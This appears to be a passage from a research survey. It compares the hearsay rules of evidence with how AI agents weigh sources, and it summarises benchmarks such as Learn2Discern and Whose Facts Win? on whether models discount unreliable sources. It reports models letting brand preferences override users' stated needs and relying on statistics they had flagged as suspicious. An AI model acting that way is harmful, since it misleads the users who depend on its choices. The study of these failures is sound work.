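| Duty | Trial staff had to keep count | Analysts had to be accurate, but the press office chose what to report | Trial doctors had to report harms |
| Observation | Staff counted the patients | Analysts inferred it from many measurements | Doctors saw the test results |
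| Checking | Trial monitors | Little until reviewers see the data | Trial monitors and regulators |
| Correction | A public trial register may give the number | Hard until the full results appear | The patients' own doctors may know |

In the hospital record, a careful nurse repeated an unreliable bystander's statement. The press release's claim of superiority is also secondhand, but its weaker source is the press office, which has a strong interest in the outcome and may be repeating careful measurements by doctors and statisticians. An agent can bypass the press office by finding the published trial or the regulator's review. To check the bystander's statement, it would have to find the bystander or a blood test.

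The admission about liver damage resembles a statement against interest under Rule 804(b)(3), one so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. The federal rule applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, but the reasoning applies more generally. A company's admission of liver damage in four patients is good evidence that there were at least four cases, but weak evidence that there were no more.

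Under Rule 803(7), the lack of an entry in a record can be evidence that something did not happen, if things of that kind are regularly recorded. For example, if a hospital regularly records every allergy patients report, a chart with no allergy entry is evidence that the patient reported none. Drug companies do not regularly list a trial's limitations in their press releases, so a release that mentions none is weak evidence that the trial had none.

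A good answer to one question can't always make up for a bad answer to another, because the questions concern different sources of error. The drafters divided the dangers of testimony into perception, memory and narration, and noted that some writers add sincerity. A strong motive to be accurate mainly protects against lying, and does much less to prevent mistakes by a witness who didn't see the event clearly.

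### Categories or case-by-case weighing

The main objection to the hearsay exceptions is that many of them rest on doubtful psychology. The theory behind the exception for excited utterances is that shock leaves people no time to invent a lie, but critics pointed out as early as 1928 that shock also makes people worse observers. The drafters acknowledged this and kept the exception, citing its support in "cases without number". Those cases show that judges favor the exception, but they don't show that excited people are accurate. Judge Richard Posner has proposed abolishing it, along with the exceptions for dying declarations and for remarks made during an event. The theory behind Rule 803(4) also has limits, since a patient who wants good treatment may still lie about how much she drinks.

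If the categories are unreliable, judges could weigh each statement on its merits instead. Jack Weinstein, later a federal judge, proposed this in 1961. A judge would compare a statement's value as proof with the risk of prejudice, the time it would take and the availability of better evidence. The parties would get advance notice, and the judge could comment to the jury on how much weight the statement deserved. The drafters rejected the proposal because it would have given judges too much discretion and made rulings harder to predict and trials harder to prepare for.

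Predictability matters in litigation because a lawyer who knows that the court will exclude the bystander's remark can advise a client to settle, or spend money on finding the bystander. In *Expanding (or Just Fixing) the Residual Exception to the Hearsay Rule* (2017), Daniel Capra, the professor who serves as the rules committee's reporter, accepts that more discretion could make cases harder to settle and more expensive, but he still argues for slightly more of it.

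Rule 807, the residual exception, already brings some case-by-case weighing into the federal rules by admitting trustworthy hearsay that fits no other exception. Until 2019, judges had to find that a statement had guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the other exceptions. Capra called this test nonsensical because the exceptions vary so widely, and showed that judges could pick whichever comparison gave the result they wanted. One judge admitted job offers as proof of what the plaintiffs could earn elsewhere by comparing them with the exception for old documents, which requires little more than age. Another excluded consumer complaints by comparing them with statements to doctors.

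The current rule instead requires "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness". The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2020) notes that judges must now also consider corroboration. The statement must still be better evidence on the point than anything else the party could obtain with reasonable effort. This requirement could exclude the bystander's remark even if a blood test confirmed it, because the test would probably be better evidence. An agent could likewise look for a better source before relying on a second-hand one.

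However, categories are less predictable than their defenders suggest. In *Keegan*, the Eleventh Circuit said it disagreed with four other appeals courts, which had followed a drafters' note allowing statements to a doctor consulted only to prepare for trial. People can also shape statements to fit a category, as the defendant in *Keegan* tried to do by telling her story to a psychologist. A company that knew agents trusted routine records could present its advertising as one.

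A reasonable compromise is for an agent to use categories as defaults and let the details of a case override them. The exceptions for business and public records work roughly like this, since courts admit such records unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. Pure case-by-case judgement is riskier for a language model than for a judge, because small changes in wording or layout can change a model's answer. If the model answers the same questions every time, its mistakes should at least be easier to find.

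### What courts have that agents lack

Admitting such records by default relies on an opponent to challenge them. Under Rules 803(6) and 803(8), the opposing side has to show that a record is untrustworthy, and it has the money and time to try. An agent that accepted any official-looking record unless somebody objected would accept nearly all of them. The excerpt in the agent's input often won't show whether a speaker had a duty or a motive, and the agent should treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution.

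The opponent can also answer hearsay after the jury has heard it. Rule 806 lets a party attack an absent speaker's credibility almost as if that person had testified, and in *Beech Aircraft* the Court treated the right to present contrary evidence as the ultimate safeguard. A textbook comes with an expert witness whom the other side can question. An agent can search for criticism of a source or have a second model argue against it, but neither step can make the press office explain why it chose one measure of success over another.

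Some of the rules do not concern reliability, so an agent has no reason to copy them. If a patient sued the drug company, she could use its press release against it under Rule 801(d)(2), however unreliable the release was, because the company can't reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Rule 803(8) lets parties in civil cases use the findings of an official investigation as proof, but doesn't let prosecutors use them against a defendant, although the findings are equally accurate in both kinds of case. The drafters set this limit to avoid conflict with the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses.

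Courts also have a fixed set of disputed questions, and the party offering a statement can say which of them it bears on, but an agent's questions change as it works. The doctor who asks today whether the drug is better may ask next week whether it is safe for a patient with liver disease. If the agent has discarded the whole release as promotional, it has lost the admission that matters most to the new question. It would do better to keep each claim, with a note of who made it and how that person knew, and judge the claims again when the question changes.

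## Learn2Discern: do models weigh sources by reliability?

An agent can trust a source for some claims and not others only if it treats sources differently. Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests this simpler ability by measuring whether a model changes its answer more when a reliable news site contradicts it than when an unreliable one does.

### Asking the same question twice

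The researchers first ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Haiti's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then tell the model that a named news site "said the answer is" some number, and ask for its answer again. The number attributed to the site is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so about one in five is correct.

The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, real search queries, World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion. Many are obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

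The reliability scores for the 132 news sites come from earlier research that combined several organisations' ratings, and the popularity scores come from PageRank, which is based on links between sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity, so that they could separate the effects of reliability and popularity. They assigned claims to sites without regard to reliability, so a high-reliability site was as likely as a low-reliability one to be credited with a wrong number.

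Let *x*₀ be the model's first answer, *x*₁ its second answer and *r* the site's reliability. The size of the change is Δ = |*x*₁ − *x*₀|, and source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and *r*. It equals 1 if the changes rise exactly in order of reliability, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A second measure uses pairs of trials that have the same question and distortion but name different sites. It is the share of pairs in which the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site, which would be half if the model ignored reliability.

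In a survey of American chatbot users, 96% of those who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source, which is the behavior this test measures.

### Scores close to zero

None of the 13 models came close to weighing sources by reliability. Their source discernment ranged from 0.019 to 0.06, and in the paired comparisons they moved further for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time.

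| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.036 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.030 | 0.00 | 66% |
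| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.01 | 54% |

Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change and how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when a site contradicted it.

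Neither popularity nor reliability mattered much, though popularity mattered about twice as much, with an overall correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03 for reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to treat popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

Larger and newer models were generally better at truth discernment but not consistently better at source discernment. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4o on truth discernment but only about half as high on source discernment. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that reasons better can tell when a number looks wrong, but knowing which sites are reliable takes facts about those sites that training may not supply. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

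Some features of the two measures push scores towards zero. The correlation pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, and a change of five is large for a percentage but trivial for a count of millions. The paired comparison avoids this problem but counts ties as half, and models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials. Even so, if half the pairs were ties, an overall figure of 52% would mean only 54% among the rest. A model that already answered every question correctly would also score zero, because it would have no reason to change its answers for any source. That may explain some of GPT-5's low score, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, since that model changed almost half of its correct answers.

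Another possible explanation for the low discernment is that the models received each claim only as a user's report, which they might reasonably discount. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that they had searched the web themselves and had either verified that the site gave this answer or found it in a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and none of these values differed reliably from zero. The text did not come from a real search tool, but presenting the claims as a user's report does not seem to have caused the low discernment.

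### Misjudging a site and ignoring the judgement

A model could fail this test because it can't distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, or because it can but doesn't adjust its answers accordingly. To separate these two causes, the researchers prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer, and to change its answer a lot for a reliable site and only a little for an unreliable one.

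The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the external scores, so they partly reflected the sites' reliability. The models' changes of answer had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, even though they had just been told to follow those ratings. Inaccurate ratings and failure to follow them therefore both contribute to poor source discernment. Measured against the external scores, discernment rose to 0.089 under this prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions as a low-effort remedy, but discernment was still very low.

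If a site's true reliability affected the answer only through the model's rating, the correlation between reliability and change should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or about 0.19, which is twice the measured correlation. One possible reason for the gap is that the model saw the site's claim before rating the site. A model that found the claimed number absurd could give the site a low rating and then barely change its answer, which would raise the 0.46 without reflecting any knowledge of the site. The 0.41 compares whole sites, so these differences between claims would probably average out. If this is right, the models' ratings of sources partly reflected how plausible they found the claims.

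A different prompt instructed models to treat the site's claim as evidence in a Bayesian calculation, weighted by the site's reliability. This also improved source discernment, but models changed their answers too readily and abandoned correct answers more often.

Models may know more about popularity than about reliability. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao and colleagues scored web domains by PageRank and found that Qwen3 32B's rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with those scores. They call this score authority, but it is essentially what Learn2Discern counts as popularity. Their test was also easier, because each list contained one domain from every level of the scale. Showing the models text from each page usually made their rankings worse. When Qwen3 8B scored a whole list at once, adding the text lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.29. An agent nearly always sees the text along with the name,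 so it may judge sources less well than tests on names alone suggest.

### Experiments that find strong preferences

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that naming a source clearly affects a model's answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables were identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the probability of an answer shifted.

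All 13 models had a consistent order of preference. The combined order put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which fits the small effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

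Repetition overturned this order. When two social media accounts each supplied a table with the same answer and a government agency supplied one with a different answer, every model favoured the social media answer. The same happened when a single account's table appeared twice. But when one table listed both accounts at the top, the models favoured the government's answer. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources supporting an answer.

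This is a serious weakness for an agent that searches the web, where dozens of sites may copy the same press release. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition.

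According to *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues attached different sources to items with the same meaning and found that models favoured some sources over others (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). Schuster and colleagues add that these preferences appeared among sources of the same type, in news, academic publishing and online shopping.

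Song and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as agents that searched the real web for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating the list so that each result appeared in every position.

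Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh the user's needs. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer and the agent chose exactly one of the two. The worse result won 68% of the time if it came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site. With the sites the other way round, it won 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians.)

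Real sites differ in ways that the judge might miss, so the researchers also swapped the site names while keeping each item's title and description. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same item 27 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's name, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 65 points more often. The effect was smaller for hotels, and for a few models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

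Training can make a model prefer one source over another. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. After training in which one shop had the better product in 80% of the examples, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. The training rewarded only good choices, but the models learned to use the shop's name to judge which product was better.

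*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for "authority bias" by putting one version of a fact in the user's question and a contradictory version in the retrieved text. All six main models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, gave more weight to the user's version. In the most extreme cases, false information was about three times as likely to mislead them if it came from the user. The result doesn't show whether models prefer one publisher to another, but it could matter to Learn2Discern, where the user reports every claim. A model that gives great weight to the user may be less influenced by which site the user names.

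### Whether the findings conflict

Learn2Discern and *Whose Facts Win?* both tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. These models showed near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern but a consistent order of preference in *Whose Facts Win?*, so the choice of models does not explain the contrast. Several differences in the designs could explain it.

Learn2Discern measures whether more reliable sources have more influence on a model, while the other experiments measure whether a source has any influence. Song and colleagues, for example, did not test whether Walmart's product descriptions are more accurate than Target's. A model that strongly favours some sources could still score zero on source discernment if those sources were no more reliable than the rest.

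Learn2Discern also compares news sites only with one another. The difference between a government agency and a stranger on social media is obvious from their names, but a model needs specific knowledge to tell a careful local newspaper from a careless one.

Learn2Discern also gives the model more to weigh besides the source. The model has already given its own answer, and the new number is often two or three times too large or too small. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the people and places are invented and both versions are plausible, so the model has almost nothing but the source to go on.

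Finally, a slight preference can decide a choice between two equal options but may not be enough to change a number. The measure in *Whose Facts Win?* can also detect a preference that leaves the final choice unchanged. Gemma 3 4B preferred a government agency to a social media account by only 3.4 points, although it preferred an agency to no source by about 30.

The findings are therefore compatible. Models respond to obvious differences between kinds of source, and to some familiar names when choosing among similar options, but within one kind of source they barely take reliability into account. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer Qwen and Llama models than in the older ones, so newer models may respond more strongly to sources without judging their reliability any better.

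### Telling the model about the source

If models know too little about sources, a system could supply the missing information. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on CONFACT, a set of 611 claims for which web searches had returned contradictory pages. They used descriptions of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets, at different stages of the fact-checking process.

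The descriptions helped a little when the model read them next to each passage while writing its answer. On the main set of claims, the F1 score (averaged over true and false claims) rose from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral. Turning the descriptions into a credibility score and ranking the passages by it lowered F1 to 62.8 for Llama 3.1 and 67.8 for Mistral. Accuracy is less informative than F1 because a system that called every claim false would be right 80% of the time.

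Ge and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. A credible source may contain little information about the claim in question, and reducing a description to one number discards useful detail. Both are reasons to doubt that a global reliability score should determine what a model reads.

People also find these judgements difficult. The study's human annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. The models' imperfect ratings in Learn2Discern may therefore be no worse than those of many readers.

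### Impressive but impossible statistics

A model that knows little about a source can still examine the source's evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models do this when sources disagree. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company will keep, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one analyst presented an estimate.

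They measured the analyst's influence as

(*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 65.5%, the influence is 0.5.

In some versions, the analyst reported an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for retention, based on a survey of 2,400 customers. The true margin for a sample that size would be almost two points either way. When the six models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the group chat, where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics had nearly as much influence as valid ones across the three topics (0.67 versus 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5).

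Some models flagged the problem in their reasoning but used the figure anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called one interval suspiciously narrow but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They could use it to tell whether a statistic was valid when the claim was presented alone, but did hardly better than chance when the claim was part of the chat.

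However, these averages combine topics with different results. The models rarely caught the impossible statistic in the marketing chat even when they saw it in isolation, so it is not surprising that they ignored it in the chat. On customer retention, where the flaw was easiest to see, the strongest models did discount it. The analyst had 72% of the total influence on Opus 4.5 with valid statistics, but 60% with impossible ones, the same as with a description of the method and no statistics. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Pradhan and Goley say that a rational reader should treat impossible statistics as no better than none, and on this topic these three models roughly did.

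The researchers then tried adding three different instructions. The first told the models to think critically, which did not help. The second told them to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third listed the exact checks that would expose the errors. The table shows the analyst's influence with valid statistics and then with impossible ones.

| Model | No added prompt | Told to check statistics | Given the exact checks |
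|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.50, 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.52, 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.46 | 0.81, 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.54, 0.26 |

The instruction to check statistics lowered trust in both valid and impossible statistics in all six models. In most of them, trust in the two fell by similar amounts, which indicates general scepticism like that of some mock jurors. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the list of exact checks also produced general scepticism, but their figures support a more favourable conclusion. With the list, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5.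 The models became better at telling good evidence from bad, although the Claude Opus and Sonnet models also trusted the good evidence considerably less.

A designer usually can't write such a list, because it requires knowing the error in advance. But models are good at spotting problems when they check each source separately, so a system could run standard statistical checks that way and pass the results to the model that writes the answer.

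### One rating for every subject

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility may depend on the claim. Their example is Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. They used only news sites, which cover many topics, because they knew of no large dataset that rates reliability for each pairing of source and claim. This reduces the problem, but a newspaper's record in political reporting may still be a poor guide to whether it has Haiti's school statistics right. A model that gave the rating little weight on such questions would therefore not be entirely wrong.

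The preference for governments in *Whose Facts Win?* may already include some claim-specific trust. Schuster and colleagues matched the agencies to the subject, so a civil registry, for instance, was the source for facts about a person. A registry is an excellent source on someone's date of birth, and the models may have responded to that match as well as to the word "registry". The newspapers had no such advantage. The researchers did not vary expertise separately, and they note that expertise can reverse the usual order of credibility. In a 1951 experiment, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

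Song and colleagues came closer to isolating a belief about one source on one subject. When a product listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying its prices were usually low. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points.

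The models therefore changed their choices when given a statement about one shop and one kind of fact. But the researchers measured only which product the models chose, so a model might have concluded that the other shop was better in general. To see whether trust had carried over, they would have had to ask about something unrelated to price, such as whether the shop describes its products honestly.

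## The river village experiment: does trust earned on one subject carry to another?

A model may have poor information, or none, about the reputations of real news sites, so it is hard to tell how far its trust in one of them extends. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) instead invented sources and put their track records in the prompt to test directly whether trust earned on one kind of claim carries over to another.

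### Two forecasters

Each prompt describes Harrow, an invented farming village where two men, Oren and Teo, predict every week what the river will do. A log lists 20 weekly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot, with each man's answer and the actual result. One man was right in 18 of the 20 weeks, and the other was right in 10, no better than tossing a coin. Guan varied which name had the better record.

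The prompt then describes an event in the village and gives an explanation for it. There are eight events, each with a natural explanation and a spiritual one. For example, the natural explanation for a fever that comes every summer is that it starts in the goat pens on the east bank, and the spiritual one is that the spirits of a burial ground send it. The prompt never includes the true cause. Separate prompts attribute the same explanation to the better forecaster, the worse one, or nobody, and the model rates how likely the explanation is to be true, from 0 to 100.

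The source contrast is

*D* = *C*(better) − *C*(worse),

where *C* is the model's rating of an explanation that the better or the worse forecaster endorses. If a model gives the goat pens 65 when the better forecaster blames them and 40 when the worse one does, the contrast is 25. A contrast of zero means that the forecasting record made no difference.

Guan tested six models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. They had little trouble reading the log. When asked how many weeks the better forecaster had been right, they gave average answers between 14 and 18, and they chose to consult him at least 96% of the time.

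| Model | New river forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Every model trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts, by 15 to 41 points. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely weigh news sites by reliability, so a record the model can see may be easier to use than a reputation it has to recall. Five of the models also trusted him more about natural causes, by 18 to 30 points, but hardly more about spiritual ones. Llama 3.3 trusted him more about new forecasts and almost nothing else.

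The five models may have trusted the forecaster too much on questions about natural causes. A good forecaster may be observant in general, so some carry-over is reasonable, but the log contains no evidence that he knows why the sheep are small or why the hens have stopped laying. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 still gave his record about as much weight on such questions as on next Sunday's water level, and more than on the river's past, such as whether the ford used to be deeper. They did not extend this trust to questions about spirits.

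### Whether spiritual claims had room to move

One objection is that the models rated the spiritual explanations so unlikely that no villager's testimony could have made them more credible. Guan calls this the floor account. The alternative is that the models treated a villager's record of forecasting the river as irrelevant to claims about spirits.

A floor effect can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats the better forecaster's endorsement as three times as likely if an explanation is true as if it is false, and treats the worse forecaster's endorsement as uninformative. The same trust then produces a source contrast of 25 points for an explanation that starts at 50%, but only about 9 points for one that starts at 5%. For an explanation that starts at zero, the contrast is zero however much the model trusts the source.

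When nobody endorsed them, the spiritual explanations got average ratings between 0 and 7, so the floor accounts for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The two Claude models started at about 4 and 5, which left room for a contrast of several points, but their contrast was below half a point. Guan also converted the ratings to log odds, which largely corrects for this squeezing near zero, and the natural contrast was still larger in all six models. That check is less informative for Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3, because both started below 2 and Guan treated any rating below 2 as 2 before converting it.

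Guan then tried to raise the very low ratings of the spiritual explanations. In a new system prompt, Guan told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life, and that everyone there knew that the river, the mill, the orchard, the ridge and the burial ground had their own spirits. This raised the average rating of unendorsed spiritual explanations to between 26 and 63.

| Model | Natural, unendorsed | Spiritual, unendorsed | Natural contrast | Spiritual contrast |
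|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 42.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 35.2 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.7 | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The gap closed in Qwen3.5, as the floor account predicts for a model that started at 0.0. It persisted in four models, although it was small in DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 carried over so little trust to either kind of cause that its results are uninformative on this question.

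The results for the Claude models and GPT-5 are fairly good evidence that these models did treat the record as irrelevant to spirits. They are not conclusive, because the new prompt both stipulated that spirits exist and gave the model a character to play, so the ratings may partly reflect the model's portrayal of a lifelong villager. Some side effects suggest that the prompt changed more than the plausibility of spirits. DeepSeek-V3's natural contrast fell by more than half, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated spiritual explanations lower when either man endorsed them than when nobody did. Every model except Sonnet 4.5 also answered each prompt only once in this version.

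### When the forecaster credits a spirit

In another part of the experiment, the better forecaster explained how he made his predictions. In some prompts he said he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in others he said the river spirit showed him what would happen. His record was the same in both versions.

With the original system prompt, every model trusted him less about natural causes when he credited the spirit. The source contrast fell from 22.9 to 7.9 in Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.5 to −4.7 in GPT-5, so GPT-5 trusted him slightly less than the man who was right half the time. His contrast on spiritual causes also fell in five models and rose by only 1.1 points in Qwen3.5. Mentioning the spirit raised DeepSeek-V3's belief in unendorsed spiritual explanations from 7 to about 30, but his endorsement still added nothing. This is further evidence that the floor does not explain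 DeepSeek-V3's gap.

These figures show that the spirit story reduced trust in other claims without increasing trust in spiritual ones. A summary statistic can hide this. Guan calculated how far the story shifted trust towards spiritual claims relative to natural ones, and the shift was positive in all six models. That result alone would suggest that the story had increased trust in spiritual claims.

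Some loss of trust seems reasonable, since a man who measures the water is probably a better judge of what makes cattle sick than one who listens to spirits. But a man who believes in spirits and still blames the goat pens has passed over the explanation that should appeal to him most, so his word might deserve extra weight.

In a third version, the forecaster credited an "intuitive sense" of the river. Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted him less than when he had measured the river but more than when he credited a spirit. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 penalised intuition at least as much as the spirit, so they may distrust any method that nobody can check.

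Sonnet 4.5 was the exception in the village where spirits exist. Its contrast on spiritual causes there was 3.0 when the better forecaster measured the water and 14.4 when the river spirit guided him. The shift towards spiritual claims appeared in all eight pairs of explanations and in all five rounds of responses. This makes sense if Sonnet 4.5 took into account how the man made his forecasts. In a world with spirits, eighteen correct forecasts from a man who consults a spirit suggest that he is in touch with it, while the same record from a man with a measuring post shows that he can read the post. No other model clearly made this distinction. Qwen3.5 also trusted the man guided by the spirit more about spiritual causes, but its trust in him about natural causes rose by a similar amount.

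### Matching speakers to subjects

Guan's first study used job titles instead of track records. It adapted an experiment from *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022), in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of meaningless statements from a scientist or a spiritual guru, such as a call to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". People found such statements more credible from the scientist. In the sample Guan used for comparison, the scientist averaged 4.34 on a seven-point scale and the guru 3.69.

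Guan had each of the six models rate the statements both as itself and in the role of 301 of the original participants, giving twelve sets of results. The spiritual leader received higher ratings than the scientist in ten sets and roughly equal ratings in the other two. Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, with phrases such as "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry". The scientist then received higher ratings in ten of the twelve sets, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

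The models evidently match speakers to subjects by default, since no prompt told them to. But both versions were nonsense, and neither speaker had any knowledge to contribute. The models were matching a job title to a vocabulary that anyone can imitate. Guan also used only two statements of each kind and had no human ratings of the physics versions, so it is unclear whether people would have switched too.

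*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of the same habit. The researchers gave models pairs of equivalent research papers with different journals or conferences attached and asked which to recommend. Models chose the paper attached to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Similarly, they chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which is consistent with their covering many subjects. Some prestigious journals also ranked highly outside their usual fields, and all these figures measure which item a model recommends, not what it believes.

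Models also respond to a speaker's rank within a field. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave models exam questions with a one-line endorsement of an answer. A small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on one medical exam fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. Every endorser worked in the field of the question, so the experiment did not test whether the physician would have been less persuasive about algebra.

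Guan's second study found that models also hold explanations in different fields to different standards. It builds on Davoodi and Lombrozo's *Varieties of Ignorance* (2022), in which people imagined a trusted expert who shared one of their beliefs but could not explain how or why it was true. Their confidence fell more for scientific beliefs than for religious ones. When the expert called the explanation "a mystery", it fell by 1.13 points for science and 0.61 for religion, on a seven-point scale. When models played the same people, it fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for science and hardly at all for religion. Guan suggests that the models may have learned this from religious writing, which often treats mystery as fitting, or from training to be respectful about faith. Such training can't have made them reluctant to doubt religion in general, because they gave religious beliefs low ratings when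 answering as themselves.

### How children limit an expert's authority

Psychologists have studied the same question in young children, who also have to learn most things from people they cannot check. Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to a dog expert and a woman who knew less about dogs. The children preferred the expert's names 64% of the time for new dogs, but only 44% of the time for unfamiliar objects, which is close to chance. These figures come from only 26 children, and an earlier study found four-year-olds willing to believe that an animal expert would know how a carburettor works.

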